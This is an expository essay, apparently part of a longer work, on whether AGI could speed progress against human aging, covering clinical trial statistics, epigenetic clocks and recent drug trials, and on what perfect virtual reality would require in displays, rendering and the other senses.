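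Olshansky and colleagues also calculated how much harder each gain becomes. Raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require a 9.5 percent cut in the risk of death, and raising women's from 88 to 89 would require a 20.3 percent cut. The Gompertz formula gives about 8 percent per extra year, close to the men's figure but far below the women's. The researchers say a life expectancy of 110 would require medicine to eliminate most of today's major causes of death, which is consistent with the cut of about 92 percent given by the formula.

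Aubrey de Grey accepts these numbers but rejects the study's title. He says the study provides solid evidence that life expectancy won't rise much without breakthroughs against aging, but no evidence that such breakthroughs are implausible. His criticism is fair, because the record of medicine that treats one disease at a time can't show what would happen if medicine slowed aging. The study itself says that its limits are not "brick walls".

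Olshansky said in AARP's *Can a Single Pill Keep You Healthy to 100?* that a drug to slow aging would be as revolutionary as antibiotics, mainly because it would keep people healthy for longer. In 2000 he made a bet with the biologist Steven Austad, who thinks the first person to live to 150 has already been born. They agree that Austad can win only with a breakthrough against aging, probably by the middle of the century.

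Newer data make a hard limit look less likely. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) covers 450 regions of western Europe between 1992 and 2019. Average yearly gains in life expectancy fell by about half, to 55 days for men and 35 for women. But gains slowed much less in the regions with the highest life expectancy, which were closest to any limit. The general slowdown was strongly associated with deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, many of which are preventable.

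Even the leading regions gained about 77 days of life expectancy a year for men and 44 for women in the 2010s. Reaching escape velocity would require gains five to eight times faster. At the average pace of 2018–2019, a century of progress would add only about 12 years. AGI would therefore have to bring a different kind of progress as well as a faster pace.

### Missing data and slow experiments

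Many biologists doubt that AI can defeat aging, because researchers lack the right data. Amodei sums up this view as "garbage in, garbage out". Researchers have huge numbers of measurements from old and young bodies, but most of these show only what changes with age, not what causes aging. Gray hair and stiff arteries both become more common with age, for example, but dyeing gray hair doesn't lengthen anyone's life. To find out whether a change matters, researchers have to reverse it and see what happens.

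He replies that they imagine AI as a tool for analyzing data, while he means a virtual biologist that also runs the research and invents new ways to measure. In FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz similarly expects the main difficulty to shift from producing data to interpreting it and choosing the best experiments.

Producing the data is still a large part of the problem for aging. The Interventions Testing Program has tested only three or four drugs a year. *A Standardized Protocol for Mouse Longevity Studies in Preclinical Drug Development* reports that few commercial laboratories can run full lifespan studies and that no standard method exists. Money and planning could fix this. Testing a thousand drugs at once might take several hundred thousand mice, a small share of the mice researchers already use each year.

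More laboratories wouldn't make the mice age faster, however. Kelly makes this objection to thinkism on The Technium, where he expects immortality to require many generations of experiments on living organisms. A mouse lives for two to three years, so only about four full-length studies fit in a decade if each depends on the one before.

Researchers can shorten the wait by starting with old mice. If a laboratory has them ready, a treatment that begins at 20 months of age gives most of its results within about a year. This could double or triple the number of rounds of experiments in a decade. It would miss treatments that work only in the young, but those wouldn't help people who are already old. The better cell and animal experiments that Amodei hopes for could help too, but nobody yet knows how well they would work for aging. Effects that appear in mice within a year also take decades to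 appear in people.

### What AI has contributed so far

The best-known result concerns Yamanaka's four proteins, which typically turn fewer than 0.1 percent of treated cells into stem cells and can take three weeks to do so. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity company, used a language model trained on proteins to redesign two of them. The model often changed more than 100 of a protein's building blocks at once, whereas researchers usually change only a few.

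Retro then tested the designs in human skin cells. More than 30 percent of the new versions of one protein, SOX2, worked better than the natural one, compared with the usual rate of under 10 percent. For the other, KLF4, the rate was nearly 50 percent. With the best combinations, the cells produced over 50 times as much of certain molecules that mark stem cells as they did with the natural proteins. Part of this difference may reflect timing, since Retro made the comparison after ten days, when the natural proteins had barely begun to work.

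All of these results come from human cells in a dish. OpenAI also reports that the new proteins left cells with less DNA damage, but their advantage over the natural ones was barely statistically significant. The main tests measured how well cells turned into stem cells, which partial reprogramming has to avoid inside a body. A more powerful protein might therefore be more dangerous. OpenAI's Sam Altman has invested in Retro, so independent tests would be especially useful.

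AI has also helped find drugs that kill senescent cells. In 2023 Felix Wong and colleagues used a neural network to search more than 800,000 molecules for candidates. They confirmed that three worked in human cells and gave one to old mice, which then had fewer senescent cells in their kidneys. The study didn't test whether the mice lived longer.

The most advanced result in people comes from rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs that mostly affects people over 60. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the drug itself. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 milliliters more air after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 milliliters less. The groups were small, and the trial measured lung function rather than survival. The disease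 causes only about one death in a hundred, so even a complete cure would add far less than a year to average life expectancy.

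## How quickly could a treatment be shown to slow human aging?

Rentosertib, the lung drug that Insilico designed with AI, is partway through clinical development. IQVIA (2026), a company that sells data and services to drug makers, reports that the median time in clinical development was 10 years in 2025, matching the longest of the past decade.

The table shows the steps for an average drug. The figures for trials and review cover 2011 to 2020 and come from a study by BIO (2021), the American biotechnology industry's trade association. The time for discovery is a common rough estimate.

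| Step | Average time | Share that succeed | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | 3–6 years | few | Thinking and laboratory work |
| Phase I, safety in tens of people | 2.3 years | 52% | Paperwork and recruitment, with weeks or months of waiting for bodies to respond |
| Phase II, first test of benefit, often in hundreds | 3.6 years | 29% | Recruitment and waiting for bodies to respond |
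| Phase III, proof of benefit, often in thousands | 3.3 years | 58% | Recruitment and waiting for bodies to respond |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | Paperwork and thinking |

The steps from first human trial to approval take 10.5 years in total, and only 7.9 percent of drugs complete them. The success rate has since fallen to 6.7 percent, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. The article attributes the decline partly to companies having already picked the easier targets, and partly to the growing share of cancer drugs, which succeed less often.

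A phase usually lasts much longer than any one patient's treatment. If a drug needs one month of dosing in phase I, six months in phase II and a year in phase III, dosing accounts for only 19 months of the 10.5 years. The rest goes to recruiting patients, setting up clinics, analyzing results, raising money and waiting for permission. AGI could do the analysis and most of the paperwork in days. It could also speed up enrollment by matching patients to trials. Faster enrollment is the largest opportunity to shorten trials, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*.

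If everything except the 19 months took no time, this drug would reach patients almost seven times faster. The speedup would be smaller for drugs against aging, because it takes much longer to see whether they have worked in the body.

### Fewer drugs for each dollar

Drug development became less efficient for about sixty years. According to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending has halved roughly every nine years since 1950, a total decline of about 80-fold after adjusting for inflation. Jack Scannell and colleagues named this pattern Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backward, a reference to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

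Over the same decades, computers became much faster, reading DNA became cheap, and robots became able to test thousands of molecules a day. The bottleneck seems to come after candidate molecules are found, when companies have to learn which ones work in people. If the bottleneck had been a shortage of candidates, these tools should have made new drugs cheaper.

AGI might predict this much better than today's researchers, but even perfect prediction would have a limited effect on cost. Failed candidates account for about 75 percent of the cost of developing a drug, so eliminating every failure would cut that cost to a quarter. This would reverse only two of the law's halvings, or 18 years of decline. To cut it further, companies would have to make each successful trial smaller, faster or cheaper.

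Scannell and colleagues also blamed more cautious regulators and the need to beat good existing drugs. A new blood pressure pill has to compete with excellent ones that cost pennies, but an aging drug would have no such rivals. The decline stopped around 2010. Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues argued in 2020 that better information, such as genetic evidence linking a protein to a disease, had helped companies choose their targets. This is some evidence that better thinking makes drug development more productive.

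AI has begun to improve the odds, though mostly in phase I, which mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body. Phase II tests whether it helps. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes an analysis of a small sample, around sixty molecules from companies built around AI. Their success rate was 80 to 90 percent in phase I and about 40 percent in phase II, which is near the historical norm. IQVIA found a phase I success rate of 75 percent for AI-enabled drugs at small companies.

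If 85 percent of drugs passed phase I and 40 percent passed phase II, and success rates in later stages stayed the same, about 18 percent would reach the market. That would be more than double the average in the table, but each successful drug would still spend just as long in trials.

### Do good drugs go faster?

Amodei thinks the trials themselves would speed up, since he blames their slowness mostly on drugs that barely work. He notes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that the average cancer drug extends life by only a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. He contrasts this with the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators cleared in nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough, and he considers about one year per drug realistic for treatments that work very well.

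In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he worried that AI would discover drugs faster than regulators could process them. He wants rules that assume these drugs will come with clearer evidence of safety and benefit than today's drugs usually do.

The COVID-19 vaccines show how quickly a trial can go. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial in late July 2020 and enrolled about 44,000 people. By November, 162 people in the placebo group had developed COVID-19, compared with 8 in the vaccine group. American regulators authorized the vaccine for emergency use in December and gave full approval the following August.

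But the vaccines had unusual advantages. Researchers had worked on mRNA and related coronaviruses for years. Governments paid for factories before the results were known, and companies overlapped trial phases normally run one after another. Most importantly, the virus was spreading so fast that the outcome the trials measured appeared within weeks. Even so, American regulators wanted at least two months of safety data after the last dose for half of the participants. The two doses were three weeks apart, so the main trial alone had to last longer than the two months Amodei proposes for the whole process.

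Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. She uses osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, as a test case. Researchers can study it in rats whose ovaries they have removed, and results in these rats predict a drug's effects in people so well that 84 percent of phase III trials succeed. But because fractures are infrequent, such a trial still typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between 500 million and a billion dollars. Only two new osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

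Teslo also points out that AI needs data from people to predict what will happen in people, so better predictions depend partly on running more trials. She favors quicker approval for small early studies. In Australia, most of these studies need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. People in the industry told her these studies start about twice as fast there as in the United States.

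### How many deaths a trial needs

Statisticians have a standard formula that helps to settle this disagreement. It applies to a trial that gives half the participants the treatment and half a placebo, and then compares how quickly people in each group die:

deaths needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

HR, the hazard ratio, is the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the placebo group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 percent when the treatment does nothing. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect.

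To detect a treatment that cuts the death rate by 20 percent (a hazard ratio of 0.8), a trial must observe about 630 deaths. If the treatment halves the death rate, about 65 are enough. Detecting a 10 percent cut takes about 2,800, so nearly everyone in a trial of 3,000 people would have to die first.

Suppose the 3,000 participants start with a yearly death rate of 2 percent, which is typical at about age 70. The rate rises by about 9 percent a year as participants age, so the trial would take about nine years to detect a 20 percent cut in the death rate and about a year and a half to detect a halving. If the rate stayed constant in the placebo group, detecting the 20 percent cut would take about 13 years, while detecting a halving would take about the same time as before.

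Amodei is therefore right that strong effects make trials much faster, and Teslo is right that confidence in a drug does not. The formula for the number of deaths a trial needs includes the size of the effect but not how sure anyone was beforehand. If an AGI were certain that its drug cut deaths by 20 percent, a trial would still have to record 630 deaths to prove it to someone who didn't trust the AGI.

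Adding participants would also shorten a trial. With 30,000 people instead of 3,000, it could detect the 20 percent cut in a little over a year. This would be expensive, but a government that expected an end to aging might be willing to pay for it.

### Slow effects and late harms

The formula assumes that the treatment lowers the death rate by the same proportion from the first day. A drug that slowed aging would probably have an effect that grew over time. Suppose it made the risk of death double every 16 years instead of every eight. On the first day, treated and untreated people would have the same risk. The treated group's risk would be 4 percent lower after one year, 19 percent lower after five years, and 50 percent lower after 16 years.

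The table compares this drug with two that take effect immediately. It uses the same formula, with a correction for effects that grow over time, and assumes that everyone's risk rises with age.

| Effect of a treatment begun at 70 | Average gain in life | Trial length with 3,000 people | With 30,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk falls 20 percent at once | 2 years | 9 years | 1.1 years |
| Risk halves at once | 6 years | 1.4 years | 2 months |
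| Risk doubles every 16 years instead of 8 | 6 years | 9 years | 4.6 years |

The last two treatments add about the same amount of life, but the one that slows aging takes more than six times as long to prove in the smaller trial. Recruiting ten times as many people only halves the wait, because the effect takes time to build up. A treatment that reversed aging could lower the risk much sooner and would be easier to test.

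Treatments that have to start in youth are the hardest to test. So few 30-year-olds die that a trial of 3,000 people that age would take about 42 years to detect a 20 percent cut in deaths, and 19 years to detect a halving.

Trials also miss rare harms. If 1,500 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. If a billion healthy people then took the drug, it could harm two million of them. Larger trials help with rare side effects but not with late ones. Around 2000, doctors in Paris and London used gene therapy to treat 20 children born without a working immune system. It worked well in most, but five developed leukemia two to six years after treatment.

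Regulators are likely to demand more safety data for a drug against aging than for most other drugs, because a healthy 40-year-old has more to lose than a person dying of cancer, who may reasonably accept greater risks.

### Can a blood test replace the wait?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a trial in place of the outcome that matters, because it changes sooner. For example, they can test a blood pressure drug by measuring blood pressure instead of counting strokes, since lower blood pressure reliably leads to fewer strokes. A good surrogate for aging could shorten a ten-year trial to one year. Amodei guesses that reliable surrogates may be the most important thing longevity research lacks.

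The leading candidates are epigenetic clocks. Cells attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to particular places on their DNA, and the tags help to control which genes a cell uses. At some places the share of cells with a tag rises with age, and at others it falls. A laboratory measures these shares in a sample of blood or tissue, and a formula turns them into an age:

predicted age = constant + weight₁ × share₁ + weight₂ × share₂ + …

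Some clocks also adjust the result for the faster changes in childhood. In 2013 Steve Horvath used about 8,000 samples from people of known age to choose 353 places on the DNA and a weight for each. His clock's typical error was under four years.

A perfect version of Horvath's clock, which predicts age, would give every 70-year-old the same reading, so it couldn't show who had aged well or who would die first. Later clocks therefore use data on health and death. GrimAge, which Ake Lu, Horvath and colleagues published in 2019, estimates smoking history and the levels of several blood proteins from the DNA tags. Among people of the same age, each extra year on this clock went with a roughly 10 percent higher risk of death, so a reading five years too high would mean about 60 percent more risk than average.

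That makes GrimAge a useful predictor, but a drug could still change the reading without slowing aging. Blood contains many types of cell with different tags, so a drug that changed the mix of cells could make a sample look younger. A drug might also change the tags themselves while leaving clogged arteries and lost brain cells as they were. In the extreme case, full reprogramming turns cells into stem cells with an age of about zero on Horvath's clock, but a person whose heart cells all became stem cells would die.

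Different clocks can also disagree. In the CALERIE trial, researchers asked roughly two-thirds of 220 healthy adults to eat 25 percent less for two years, and those participants managed about half that reduction. A clock called DunedinPACE, which estimates how fast a person is currently aging, slowed by 2 to 3 percent. The GrimAge clock showed no clear change. Nobody knows which of the two better predicts how long these people will live.

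AGI might make this problem worse before making it better. If it searched a million molecules for those that most lowered a clock's reading, it would find some that slow aging and others that lower the reading only because of the clock's errors. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle in economics that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it directly. Amodei recognizes the danger and asks for measures that are hard to game.

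A drug can improve a surrogate measure and still make patients more likely to die. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with more irregular beats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers later ran a large trial, 63 of the 755 patients on two of these drugs died over an average of about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

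To validate a clock, researchers would have to show that people live longer when a drug lowers the clock's reading, and that this holds for several kinds of drug. Similar work on bone density took 12 years, according to Teslo, even though many trials had already recorded both bone density and fractures. She blames scattered data, weak funding and an unnecessarily slow approval process more than a lack of scientific ability, so AGI and willing governments might do such work much faster.

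No drug has yet been shown to slow aging in people, so researchers have no proven treatment to test aging clocks against. They can still test the clocks on stored blood from old trials of drugs that prevented deaths by means other than slowing aging, and AGI could do this quickly where the samples exist. But the first convincing test of a clock will probably need at least one long trial that also counts deaths or serious illnesses.

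### What regulators accept in 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs for particular conditions and has not counted aging among them. In March 2026, Transposon Therapeutics (2026), which is developing a drug against inflammation in old age, noted that the FDA had not approved any therapy to extend healthspan, the years a person lives in good health. But in 2025 the company Loyal said the FDA had accepted early evidence that one of its drugs could lengthen the lives of older dogs.

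Another part of the American government, the health research agency ARPA-H, has committed $144 million to seven institutions to find early markers of aging and test treatments in people. Texas Public Radio's *San Antonio's Barshop Institute to test three approved drugs for slowing aging* (2026) describes the largest of these projects, the institute's VITAL-H trial. The trial will give 726 adults in their 60s rapamycin, the diabetes and weight-loss drug semaglutide, the diabetes drug dapagliflozin or a placebo, and follow them for three years.

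VITAL-H can't measure lifespan. At ordinary death rates, about 26 of the 726 participants would die during the trial, or about 13 in each comparison of a drug with the placebo. By the formula above, 13 deaths are enough to detect a drug's effect only if it cuts deaths by almost 80 percent. The researchers will instead track biological markers and "intrinsic capacity", a World Health Organization measure that combines movement, thinking, senses and vitality. If a drug kept people stronger and sharper, that would be valuable in itself, and the trial would also show whether the markers changed as well.

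### The metformin trial that hasn't started

The best-known proposal for a trial of an anti-aging treatment is TAME, short for Targeting Aging with Metformin. Metformin is a cheap diabetes drug that doctors have prescribed for decades. Nir Barzilai of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine and his colleagues want to give either metformin or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 who don't have diabetes, and follow them for six years.

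The trial would count the first time each participant had any of several serious events, such as a heart attack, a stroke, cancer, dementia or death, instead of counting only deaths. Together, these events are more common than deaths. If about 5 percent of participants had one each year, the trial would reach 630 events in a little under five years. Barzilai's team discussed this design with the FDA in 2015, and the agency was open to it.

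More than ten years later, TAME does not appear to have enrolled anyone, mainly for lack of money. Metformin's patents have expired, so no company would earn much from a good result. A lack of ideas did not cause the delay, so an AGI could have shortened it mainly by persuading someone to fund the trial.

The case for metformin has also weakened. A widely cited study found that diabetics on the drug lived longer than people without diabetes, but later research has not consistently confirmed this, according to mindbodygreen's *Could This Common Diabetes Drug Actually Change How We Age?*. In people with metabolic syndrome, a group of risk factors that includes high blood sugar, metformin made diabetes less likely but did not prevent cancer, heart disease or death. Live Well News' *Lifestyle cut chronic disease. Metformin did not* (2026) reports on 1,173 people from an American diabetes trial,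 about two decades after it began. Those who had changed their diet and exercise had developed fewer chronic diseases, while those who had taken metformin did no better than the placebo group.

One analysis found that people taking metformin were about three years younger by an epigenetic clock. If the drug had really made their bodies three years younger, their risk of death should have been about 23 percent lower. The trials show no sign of so large a benefit. The trials involved different people from the analysis, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the clock was wrong, but it shows why a younger clock reading can't yet substitute for evidence that people live longer.

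Aging-US's *Metformin Emerges as a Promising Candidate at the Intersection of Aging* (2026) reports that scientists who reviewed the evidence in August 2026 think researchers must first work out which people metformin might help and which outcomes to measure.

### An AI-designed drug in patients

Rentosertib is a better example of what AI can speed up. Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing a protein to target to having a molecule ready for safety tests, a stage that often takes several years. Human trials proceeded at a more ordinary pace. After a preliminary study of tiny doses in late 2021, phase I began in February 2022. The phase IIa trial enrolled its first patients in 2023, and the results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025.

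The phase IIa trial randomly assigned 71 patients with lung scarring at 22 hospitals in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules. Neither patients nor doctors knew who received what. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects occurred in 71 percent of the placebo group and 72 to 83 percent of each treated group, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhea.

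Breathing improved on the highest daily dose, with an average gain of 98 milliliters, but only 18 patients received that dose and 17 the placebo, so the results are very uncertain. The plausible range for the average change is a gain of 11 to 186 milliliters in the treated group, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 in the placebo group. The result justifies a bigger trial but doesn't prove that the drug works.

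Rentosertib remained unapproved in 2026. For comparison, the main trial of nerandomilast, which American regulators approved for the same disease in 2025, followed almost 1,200 patients for a year. It is also much easier to test a treatment for lung scarring than one for aging, because untreated patients with lung scarring get measurably worse within months.

### The first attempt to make human cells younger

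Partial reprogramming, which briefly exposes cells to some of Yamanaka's proteins, reached its first patient in June 2026. Life Biosciences (2026), a Boston company, announced that a participant had received its gene therapy ER-100. The trial includes people with glaucoma, which slowly destroys the optic nerve, and people whose optic nerve has suddenly lost blood flow.

A doctor injects a harmless virus into one eye, where it carries three genes into the nerve cells. NDTV's *Sci-Fi Becomes Reality* (2026) explains that the patient then takes an antibiotic for several weeks to switch the genes on. The genes should switch off again when the patient stops taking it. The company left out Yamanaka's fourth gene because of its link to cancer. According to Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial*, the researchers chose the eye partly because any harm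 should stay there.

The trial will include about 18 people and will mainly test safety, although the researchers will also measure vision. The treatment had restored some vision in mice and monkeys. The headlines about reversing aging go well beyond what a trial of this size can show. At the end of November, John Griffin's enthusiastic newsletter about the work, *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean* (2026), still described the underlying theory as unproven in people.

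David Sinclair, a Harvard geneticist who co-founded the company, believes aging comes largely from cells losing the instructions for which genes to use, and that reprogramming can restore them. If a patient's vision improved, that would support his idea for one kind of nerve cell, but it wouldn't show that the treatment could reach the heart or brain safely, or that anyone would live longer. The FDA advises developers to follow patients for up to five years after gene therapy with this type of virus, so some safety results may not arrive until after 2030.

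## What would perfect virtual reality require?

Better thinking can help more with virtual reality (VR) than with fusion or aging, because much of VR is software and people can judge a new version within minutes by putting on a headset. But this applies mostly to sight and sound. Simulating the other senses requires machines that push on the body or release chemicals, or else a direct connection to the brain.

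### How many pixels would fool the eye?

An eye test counts vision as normal, or 20/20, if a person can make out details one-sixtieth of a degree wide. *Toward Standardized Classification of Foveated Displays* (2019) gives the usual conversion to about 60 pixels per degree. A person's whole field of view is about 200 degrees wide and 130 degrees high, so a display that filled it at this sharpness would need

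(200 × 60) × (130 × 60) ≈ 94 million pixels

With 24 bits of color per pixel and 120 images a second, that makes about 270 gigabits a second before compression. A headset would need roughly 1.6 times as much, because it has to draw the middle of the view twice, once from each eye's position.

Sixty pixels per degree is also too low. *Resolution limit of the eye* (Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk, 2024) measured when extra sharpness stopped being visible to 18 people as the researchers moved a screen toward and away from them. The average limit was 94 pixels per degree, and some people reached 120. At 94, the display needs 230 million pixels and about 660 gigabits a second.

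The brain receives far less than this. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, played videos of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded the signals their nerve cells sent. They calculated that the roughly 100,000 fibers in a guinea pig's optic nerve together carry about 875,000 bits a second. A human optic nerve has about ten times as many fibers, which suggests roughly 9 megabits a second per eye.

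The human figure is an estimate that assumes a human fiber carries as much data as a guinea pig's and that each fiber's signal is independent, although neighboring fibers carry some of the same information. Even a severalfold error would matter little, because the 94-million-pixel display needs about 15,000 times as much data as both optic nerves carry.

Much of the difference arises because people see sharply only where they are looking. Ashraf and colleagues found that the limit for black-and-white detail falls by a factor of 2.3 just ten degrees from the center of gaze. A simplified version of the formula they fitted is

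visible pixels per degree = 94 / (1 + 0.13 × degrees from the center of gaze)

Over the whole field of view, this adds up to about 5 million pixels for each eye, around 2 percent of the 230 million. A headset can track the eyes with small cameras and draw fine detail only where they point, a method called foveated rendering. Valve's Steam Frame, which went on sale in September 2026, does something similar when it streams images from a computer, according to the buyer's guide *Highest Resolution VR Headset 2026* (2026).

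The sharp region has to follow the eyes quickly, because they jump to a new target several times a second. Rachel Albert and colleagues found in 2017 that people could tolerate a total delay of about 50 to 70 milliseconds, which current equipment can achieve. Foveated rendering reduces the computing needed but not the number of pixels, because the wearer might look at any part of the screen. To reduce the pixel count as well, a headset would have to move a small, sharp image in front of the eye to follow the wearer's gaze.

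Sound is much easier. Two channels of high-quality audio take about 2.3 megabits a second. The main difficulty is that people locate sounds partly by how their own ears filter them, so a convincing system has to adjust to the shape of each listener's ears.

### What the best headsets lack

The sharpest headset on sale in October 2026 is the Pimax Crystal Super, which its maker rates at 50 to 57 pixels per degree. It needs a powerful gaming computer. The table compares some other devices with human vision, using makers' figures where they exist. Makers measure sharpness in different ways, so small differences in sharpness mean little. The width for Apple's headset comes from Engadget's *The best VR headsets for 2026*.

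| | Pixels per degree | Field of view in degrees | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human vision | 94 | 200 × 130 | |
| Apple Vision Pro | 34 | 100 wide | On sale |
| Meta Quest 3 | 25 | 110 × 96 | On sale |
| Meta VR Glasses | 37 | 70 × 66 | Due in spring 2027 |
| Meta Tiramisu | 90 | 33 × 33 | Prototype from 2025 |
| Meta Boba 3 | 30 | 180 × 120 | Prototype from 2025 |

Meta's Tiramisu prototype nearly matches the eye's sharpness and its Boba 3 prototype nearly matches the eye's field of view, but no device does both. *Windows on the Future* (Jaloza, 2025), Meta's own account of the prototypes, acknowledges that no VR system has passed the "visual Turing test", which requires that the wearer can't tell a virtual scene from a real one.

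Brightness is another weakness. UploadVR's *Meta Tiramisu "Hyperrealistic VR" Hands-On* reports that the Quest 3 and Vision Pro deliver only around 100 nits, the standard unit of screen brightness, while a sunny day reaches tens of thousands. Meta's Tiramisu headset reaches 1,400, and its brightness and contrast impressed the reviewer more than its sharpness did. Virtual lights looked real to him, whereas on a Quest 3 they looked like colored stickers. But Tiramisu's lenses are 63 millimeters thick, and he had to hold the headset up to his face. Meta is working on a successor with 26-millimeter lenses and a 90-degree view, but it would lose half the brightness and a third of the sharpness.

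Headsets also have trouble with focus. When people look at something close, their eyes turn inward and the lens in each eye changes shape. Most headsets show everything at one fixed focal distance, so the eyes turn toward a nearby virtual object while their lenses must stay focused farther away. This can cause blur and tired eyes. Meta has been working since 2015 on lenses that change focus, and in 2023 it combined them with a very sharp display in a prototype, according to its *Demo or Die* (2023).

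Delay matters most when the wearer's head turns. If the head turns at 100 degrees a second, a 20-millisecond delay leaves the image two degrees out of place, or 120 pixels on a display with 60 pixels per degree. The world then seems to swim, which can make people sick. Headsets reduce the error by predicting where the head will be and shifting each image just before showing it.

An AGI could probably design better lenses quickly, since how light passes through glass is well understood and a computer can test millions of designs. Factories would still have to make the screens. According to Jaloza, Boba's screens went from about 2,000 by 1,000 pixels per eye to 4,000 by 4,000 over eight or nine years, so the number of pixels doubled roughly every three years. Raising Boba 3's sharpness to 94 pixels per degree would require ten times as many pixels, which would take about ten years at that pace.

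Even a working idea can take years to reach customers. Meta first showed realistic virtual copies of people more than seven years ago and now plans to bring them to its VR glasses, which go on sale in 2027 (Heaney 2026, *Hologram*).

### Worlds that a model makes up

Someone also has to make the world that a headset shows. A video game stores its world as shapes, positions and rules, and calculates from these what the player should see. Artists and programmers can spend years building a large world.

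Google DeepMind's Genie series instead uses "world models", trained programs that can make up a scene as the user moves through it, without storing a map. The first Genie learned from videos of simple games, with no record of which buttons the players had pressed. One part of the program compressed each image into a short code. Another compared successive images to infer what action could explain the change between them. A third learned to predict the next image from the earlier ones and the action.

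AI-generated virtual worlds have improved quickly. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) reports that Genie 2, released in late 2024, retained places for only about 10 seconds after they went out of view and couldn't run in real time. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) announced a version that produces 24 images a second at 1,280 by 720 pixels and keeps a world consistent for a few minutes. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced that Google was opening it to paying American subscribers in January 2026. Each world lasted at most 60 seconds at launch. Users can now also start from American locations in Google Street View, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*.

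Consistency is hard because the model bases each image on its own earlier ones. Small errors quickly build up, according to Google, quoted in PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025). When a user returns to a place after a minute, the model has to find the relevant images from a minute earlier, several times a second. The Decoder reports that Genie 3 uses at most about a minute of earlier detail, so someone who left a virtual house for an hour might return to different furniture. R&D World lists other limits that Google admits, including a small set of possible actions and crude physics when several characters interact.

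Of the things VR still lacks, generated worlds would benefit most from better AI, because the work is done on computers and tests take minutes. An AGI could also avoid the memory problem by writing an ordinary game world that stores the position of every chair, and using a world model only to make it look real. It could also play the characters.

Computing power is the main physical limit. Genie 3 produces about 22 million pixels a second. A 94-million-pixel display running at 120 images a second needs 11 billion, about 500 times Genie 3's output. Foveated rendering, which draws full detail only where the eye is looking, needs 1.2 billion at 5 million pixels per eye, about 54 times Genie 3's output.

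Google has not said how much computing Genie 3 needs per user. If that took one kilowatt, and power use grew in proportion to the number of pixels, a full-quality world would take 54 kilowatts per person even with foveated rendering, which is far too much for everyday use. Ho and colleagues estimated that the present type of chip could become 340 times more efficient, which would cut this to about 160 watts. A stored world would probably need less, since the computer would not have to generate the scene again for every image. Tiramisu's demonstrations already ran in real time on one powerful desktop computer, though only for a small window.

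### Touch, balance, taste and smell

The palm side of a hand has about 17,000 touch-sensitive nerve fibers. One of the most advanced gloves on sale, made by the American company HaptX, presses on the hand with about 135 tiny air-filled pockets and can hold back the fingers when they close around a virtual cup. The wearer carries a pack that supplies the air.

But a glove can't stop the arm from passing through a virtual table. A real table pushes back because it stands on the floor. To produce the same force, a device would have to push against the floor or a wall, so convincing touch for the whole body needs something like a robotic suit attached to a frame. The suit would need to adjust its forces about a thousand times a second, because a slower machine makes hard surfaces feel soft or shaky. AGI could design a lighter suit with better motors, but users would still have to wear it.

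The sense of balance is even harder to simulate. Each inner ear has three curved canals that sense rotation, and two small organs that sense gravity and acceleration in a straight line. A display can create a feeling of movement, just as passengers can feel that their own train is moving when the next one pulls away. But a display doesn't stimulate the inner ear, so the eyes detect motion that the balance organs don't. Most researchers think this conflict is the main cause of motion sickness in VR.

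Real acceleration takes space. A virtual car that gains speed at 3 meters per second squared for five seconds covers

½ × 3 × 5² = 37.5 meters

so a room that reproduced the feeling exactly would have to be at least that long, with more space for stopping. Flight simulators use a trick instead. The inner ear can't tell acceleration from gravity, so tilting the seat back feels like speeding up. A tilt of about 18 degrees gives the right push for this car. But the tilt has to be slow enough to go unnoticed, about 3 degrees a second, so it takes six seconds, by which time the car has stopped accelerating. Tilting also can't produce the feeling of weightlessness. Only falling does that.

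Electricity could bypass the problem. In galvanic vestibular stimulation, electrodes behind the ears pass a weak current through the skin and make a person feel that they are tilting or swaying. Some experiments have reduced motion sickness this way. But the current reaches the nerves from all the balance organs on one side at once, so it can't reproduce an arbitrary movement such as a somersault.

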